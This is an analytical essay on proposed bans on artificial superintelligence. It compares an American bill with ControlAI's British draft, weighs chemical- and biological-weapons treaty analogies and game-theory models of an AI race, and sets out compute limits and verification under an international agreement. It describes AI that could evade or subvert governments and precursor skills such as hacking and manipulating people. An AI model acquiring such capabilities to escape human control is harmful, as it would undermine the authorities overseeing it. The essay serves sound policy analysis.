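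The word "match" makes the ban much broader. The definition would cover a system that did office work, translation and programming about as well as a competent person. That would be human-level AI, which most people distinguish from superintelligence. Other descriptions of the bill use a higher threshold. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced a ban on systems that "surpass human intelligence", and the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes a system that "exceeds" human cognitive ability.

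The definition also leaves open which people to compare the system with, and how many tasks count as a broad range. Someone could argue that existing chatbots qualify. The federal agency that the bill would create might then have to supervise the destruction of products that millions of people use.

One reason to ban human-level AI as well as superintelligence is that it might be able to do AI research, and could then help to produce superintelligence quickly. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes halting development before that point for the same reason. But a ban on human-level AI gives up far more than a ban on superintelligence, and a voter who supports the narrower ban may not want the broader one.

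ControlAI, the campaign group that Andrea Miotti runs, drafted the British bill. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* instead defines superintelligence by what it could do to the state. The definition covers AI that can seriously damage national security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

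| | American bill | British bill, in ControlAI's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Test for superintelligence | Matches or exceeds people across many tasks, or could disempower humanity | Could seriously damage national security by defeating or evading the authorities |
| Other restrictions | A pause on advanced AI until a new agency has set rules | Controls on computing power, dangerous skills and automated AI research |
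| Maximum penalty for a person | 20 years in prison | Life in prison |
| Maximum penalty for a company | "Corporate death penalty", which normally means dissolving it | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |

The British definition fits the ground of lost control much better. It would exclude a medical system that could not evade the police, however far it surpassed human doctors. It might include a system that was good only at hacking, if that system could disable an army's communications. Including such a system seems right if the worry is about control, though "superintelligence" is then an odd name for the class.

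Nobody can safely test whether a system could defeat the British Army, so ControlAI also targets what it calls precursors, the steps that might lead to such a system. Ministers would have to monitor large suppliers of computing power and list four skills that a system might exercise without meaningful human direction: hacking, manipulating people into serious harm, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology such as biological weapons. Anyone who deliberately set out to materially improve one of these skills in a system would commit the main offence. So would anyone who deliberately had AI systems do much of the work of AI research without a person approving each stage.

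For deliberate offences, the draft in effect rules out a developer's defence that the work "was intended to produce benefits of any kind".

A security firm would probably be breaking the law if it trained an AI system to break into its clients' networks to find security holes before criminals did.

The draft therefore moves much of the problem of definition from "superintelligence" to "material improvement". That is progress, because experts can measure whether a model has become better at hacking. But models tend to get better at hacking as they get better at programming, so the rule could affect almost any developer of advanced AI. The draft partly allows for this by requiring ministers to prescribe precautions in proportion to the risk, and to show Parliament that they are no more restrictive than necessary.

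### What has happened to the bills

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the British bill on 8 September 2026 under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short case for a new law. Parliament listed its second reading for 13 November. *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories of a letter supporting the bill included 15 former ministers, and that they also wanted Burnham to use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a treaty.

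The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. It was exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. Ministers gave a fuller reason when they rejected a separate proposal for an emergency power to shut down dangerous AI systems. According to Mondaq, the Cabinet Office said Britain cannot "simply turn AI off", because people could still develop or misuse the systems elsewhere. The same reasoning would count against a purely national ban, but ControlAI's draft would also require ministers to seek a worldwide one.

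Backbenchers' bills rarely become law, and Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* described this one as unlikely to progress much further without government support. On 30 November Burnham proposed his own international agreement, the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists its four aims, none of which is a ban: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

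The American bill is also unlikely to pass. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the Senate version (S. 5493) and the House version (H.R. 10538) are still in committee, and that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections. A new Congress meets in January, and unless the bill passes before then, its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. President Trump, who could veto it, has made winning the AI race against China a priority, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

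### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

Chlorine makes drinking water safe, and in 1915 the German army used it to kill soldiers at Ypres. Banning chlorine itself would have closed waterworks, so the Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, bans a purpose instead. It defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless somebody holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, farming, medicine or protection against chemical attack, and the type and quantity fit that purpose.

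This definition is useful because it covers poisons that nobody has invented yet. The convention also lists chemicals that need closer supervision. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the most dangerous group, which includes the nerve agent sarin, and only for a few purposes such as medical research. Factories may make large amounts of phosgene, a First World War poison gas that is also used to make plastics, but governments must declare the sites.

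Inspectors can infer a factory owner's intentions by comparing what he holds with what he says he is doing. A laboratory that studies antidotes needs a few grams of sarin, so one that has barrels of it is probably lying about its work.

Inspectors have much less evidence of an AI model's intended use. The same model can write a patient's discharge letter and search for flaws in a power station's software. Even that search may be innocent, since defenders and attackers look for the same flaws. Inspectors also can't infer the intended use from the number of copies, because a single copy can serve every purpose and anyone who has it can make more.

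The convention's method suits AI systems that people might misuse, and the EU took a similar approach when it banned particular practices. But a rule about purpose would also not address the main fear about superintelligence, which does not depend on what its builders intend, so legislators have to define the capability itself.

### Can governments ban something that does not exist?

British ministers have been cautious about whether superintelligence is possible. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) quotes the technology minister Kanishka Narayan, who cited "considerable debate and uncertainty" but said people must take the possibility seriously. Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a similar reply in the House of Lords that people still dispute the definition of superintelligence and whether anyone can achieve it.

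Governments have often banned things in advance, as they did with blinding lasers and nuclear weapons in orbit. Some critics conclude that a ban would be premature, but if a technology might be impossible to recall, governments that wait for the first example before banning it could be too late.

If superintelligence turned out to be impossible, a ban on it alone would do almost no harm, because it would forbid something nobody could do. The main harm would come from the rules about precursors, since a cap on computing power would block some useful systems whether or not superintelligence was possible. The objection is right that lawmakers have no superintelligent system to examine, so they should expect to get some of these rules wrong and provide for regular review.

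### Would licensing survive competition?

Licensing can work even when companies compete. Drug companies compete fiercely, but they all need approval from the same regulator, so none of them can get ahead by skipping trials. Competition between countries is harder to manage. If American officials held back a system for two years, a Chinese company might release an equivalent first, and the officials would have a strong reason to relax their standards.

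Competition from other countries counts against any purely national rule, whether it is a ban or a licence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States stopped development alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped but nobody enforced the rule elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years.

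Critics often go further and say that no country would ever have a reason to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on what others choose. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its seven authors, including Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban.

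The players are two states, one of which may be ahead of the other. Each chooses once, either to race towards superintelligence or to pause for safety. A state that pauses moves more slowly, but if it wins, its system is certain to be safe. A state that races has a 15% chance of losing control of its system if it wins. The payoffs are:

- 1 for a state that wins safely.
- 1 − *W* for a state whose rival wins safely. *W* is the winner's advantage, which runs from 0, when the loser does just as well, to 1, when the winner takes everything.
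- −*C* for both states if the winner loses control.

A state whose rival is pausing does better to pause too when *C* is at least:

*W* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−*B*)) × *q* − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a winner that raced keeps control, which is 0.85, and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. *B*, the boost from racing, equals (1 − *s*) ÷ *σ*, where *σ* is uncertainty about the technology. When *σ* is small, the state that is ahead almost always wins.

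A state whose rival is racing does better to pause anyway when *C* is at least:

*sW* ÷ (1 − *s*) × (e^*B* − 1) × *q* − 1

For two evenly matched states, *q* is 0.5, and the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (*W*) | Uncertainty (*σ*) | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | *C* above 1.6 | *C* above 8.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 5.9 |
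| 1 | 0.2 | *C* above 0.8 | *C* above 2.2 |

In the top row, both states race if they think a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as victory is good. If they think it is more than 8.9 times as bad, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those values, each wants to pause if the other will but races if it expects the other to race, so the outcome depends on whether they trust each other. A smaller prize for the winner or more uncertainty about the technology makes pausing easier.

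Unequal states can end up in a worse position. Suppose one state is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning an even contest, with the other settings as in the top row. The leader will pause once *C* passes about 1.4, even if its rival races, because it will probably win anyway. The state that is behind will keep racing until *C* passes about 3.6, because the leader's pause gives it a chance to overtake.

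### What the game does and does not support

These figures don't necessarily show that every state should stop at once, even though extinction is surely more than nine times as bad for a government as supremacy is good. In the model, states that pause are still in the contest, and one of them eventually wins. In the top row of the table, a state that pauses has an 18% chance of beating a rival that races, and that chance of a safe victory is the only reason to pause alone.

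Under a real ban, a state that stopped would have no chance of winning the prize. If its rival raced, the risk of catastrophe would still be 15%. In that version of the game, racing is therefore always the better response to a rival that races, however terrible the catastrophe.

Two states could still both keep to a ban. Suppose each values the present situation at 0.5, and either could be sure of winning if it secretly broke the ban. Cheating would then be worth 0.85 − 0.15*C*, which is less than 0.5 once *C* is above about 2.3. Fear of extinction could easily deter cheating, but each state would need good evidence that the other had stopped.

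The model also leaves out licensing. In it, a state can only race or pause. Roussel and colleagues suggest adding a third choice, continuing development with more care, which they expect to be rational in some narrow circumstances. So the paper answers the claim that stopping can never serve a country's interests, but it does not show that a ban would work better than licences.

Governments also act on the danger they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments now perceive more danger than they used to, and cite opinion polls, the AI safety summits and the new safety institutes. This is fair evidence of concern, but a government can fund a safety institute without being willing to stop development.

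*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, another supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues, much as Des Browne does, that no country would cheat if its leaders understood the threat. On this view, people who expect cheating imagine that building superintelligence offers a 95% chance of great power and a 5% chance of death, when it would really be suicide. As evidence that even reckless states avoid suicide, the supplement cites the fact that North Korea has never used its nuclear weapons. But North Korea built those weapons, against international law, because its leaders expected to control them, and a government might expect to control a superintelligence too.

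When countries are competing, the best argument for a ban over licensing is that other countries could check compliance with a ban more easily. Foreign inspectors might be able to tell whether a country was training a very large model, but they would find it much harder to tell whether its regulators had tested that model honestly.

### What a worldwide ban would have to control

Researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025 to show what such checks might involve. The United States and China would lead a coalition, and each could gather its own evidence about the other. The main limits apply to the number of calculations used to train a model:

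| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |

The draft's limit on training is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as many calculations as the draft would permit. According to Landes, the American bill's pause would start at 10²⁵ calculations, ten times the draft's limit. The researchers chose a cautious limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. People could keep using existing models.

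Nobody could keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or the equivalent, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each can do roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second in a number format that developers often use for training. Running at half speed, the 16 chips would need about four years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ calculations, so a hidden cluster of that size would not be much use for breaking the limit quickly.

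The draft would also prohibit research that advances AI towards superintelligence or would make cheating harder to detect. It calls restricting research "normally a bad idea" but gives three reasons for doing so. First, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year. At that rate, in a little over four years an unmonitored run of 10²² calculations could match what takes 10²⁴ today. Second, a single discovery can bring several years of progress at once, as the transformer, the design behind modern language models, is estimated to have done. Third, researchers might find a way to build AI that needs far less computation.

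These reasons are sound if the ban is meant to last for decades. The case for restricting research is weaker for a ban of two or three years, because governments could lower the limits as algorithms improved.

To enforce the agreement, countries would trace existing chips through sales records, electricity use and intelligence work, and track new ones from the few factories that can make them. They would also interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the forbidden research, which would make monitoring them easier. Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face sanctions first. Other states might eventually disrupt their projects by other means, which Yudkowsky and Soares accept could include military force.

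### Chemical inspectors and the Soviet germ programme

The Chemical Weapons Convention is enforced by inspectors from an organisation in The Hague, who visit declared factories. They also watched governments destroy more than 70,000 tonnes of declared weapons. The United States was the last to finish, in 2023. Any member can also demand a surprise inspection of another, although none did so in the convention's first 25 years.

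The inspectors did not find every weapon. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but it kept some back, and investigators later found that its air force had gone on using sarin and chlorine. Still, inspections removed most of the world's declared chemical weapons, and no government could have confirmed this just by trusting the others.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and soon afterwards set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories that claimed to make medicines. The network became part of the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Soviet officials blamed bad meat. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir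 Pasechnik, one of its senior scientists, defected to Britain in 1989. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

Many Soviet scientists believed the Americans were secretly doing the same, and without inspections nobody could show them otherwise. According to the draft agreement, AI chips would create a similar problem, because China and America would each assume the other was hiding some.

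Large-scale AI training is easier to inspect than work on germs. A scientist can grow a dangerous culture from one vial in an ordinary laboratory, while the most capable AI still needs huge data centres. Research on algorithms is closer to the Soviet biological weapons programme, because it looks like ordinary work and leaves little for an inspector to find.

The ban on biological weapons did some good even though the Soviet Union cheated for two decades, because most other countries obeyed it. But if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, one successful violation would defeat a ban on superintelligence. Licensing has the same problem, since an unlicensed superintelligence would be just as dangerous as a banned one.

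ControlAI's British draft could not solve this alone. It would let inspectors enter business premises and test AI systems. But it would apply only where a substantial part of the work, or the direction of it, took place in Britain, so a company could avoid the law by moving both abroad.

### Bans that leave something open

Many successful bans were easier to accept because people had substitutes or could get exemptions. Farmers could replace the insecticide DDT with other chemicals, and the 2001 treaty that restricts it still lets countries spray it against mosquitoes that carry malaria. Without that exemption, more people might have died of malaria in countries that had no affordable alternative.

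An exemption can also allow a few people to keep working on something dangerous. After smallpox died out in the late 1970s, laboratories gave up or destroyed their stocks of the virus until only two, one American and one Soviet, officially held any. Researchers there can still study vaccines and drugs under international supervision. A similar arrangement for AI would allow only one closely watched international project to work towards superintelligence. The draft agreement mentions such a project as a possible condition for lifting its restrictions.

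The smallpox case also shows the danger of exemptions. According to Ken Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat before he defected in 1992, the Soviet Union was secretly producing smallpox as a weapon while it held one of the official stocks. An exempted AI project could similarly provide cover for banned work, or its developers could lose control of the system. The exemption would be reasonable only if the project's staff had a way to tell when to stop.

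Less capable systems can substitute for superintelligence in most of what people want from AI. This makes a narrow ban on superintelligence easier to defend than a ban using the American definition, which could also forbid the human-level systems that might serve as substitutes.

### Where licensing is the better choice

Licensing has advantages over a ban. Officials can approve a useful system and refuse a dangerous one, and they learn from each application. Developers have a reason to invest in safety, because a safer product gets them into the market, and a ban removes that reason for the systems it forbids. Voters may prefer licensing too, since support for a ban fell sharply in the AI Policy Institute's poll when the alternative was mandatory safety standards.

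Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, favours regulation of this kind. In November 2026 he proposed risk assessments, audits, independent evaluators and measures to control the pace of development, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*. His advice calls for some caution because his company would profit from being allowed to continue, but the proposals would be sensible for any system whose failures people could survive and correct.

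Companion chatbots for children are good candidates for licensing. A regulator could require trials, measure the effect on children's sleep and friendships, and withdraw harmful products. Some autonomous weapons could also pass a meaningful test, such as a gun that shoots down missiles over open sea. International law already requires many states to review whether a new weapon is lawful, but each army in effect licenses itself, which is why the ICRC wants common limits.

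Licensing is the weaker option for superintelligence because it depends on a test that does not exist. But that alone does not justify a ban, because a ban also needs a workable definition and inspectors whom rival states will admit. The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and require federal approval for the advanced systems below it. This division makes sense if legislators set the boundary where testing stops being reliable. Human-level performance may be far from that point, and a permanent ban would keep the boundary at human level even after the tests improved.
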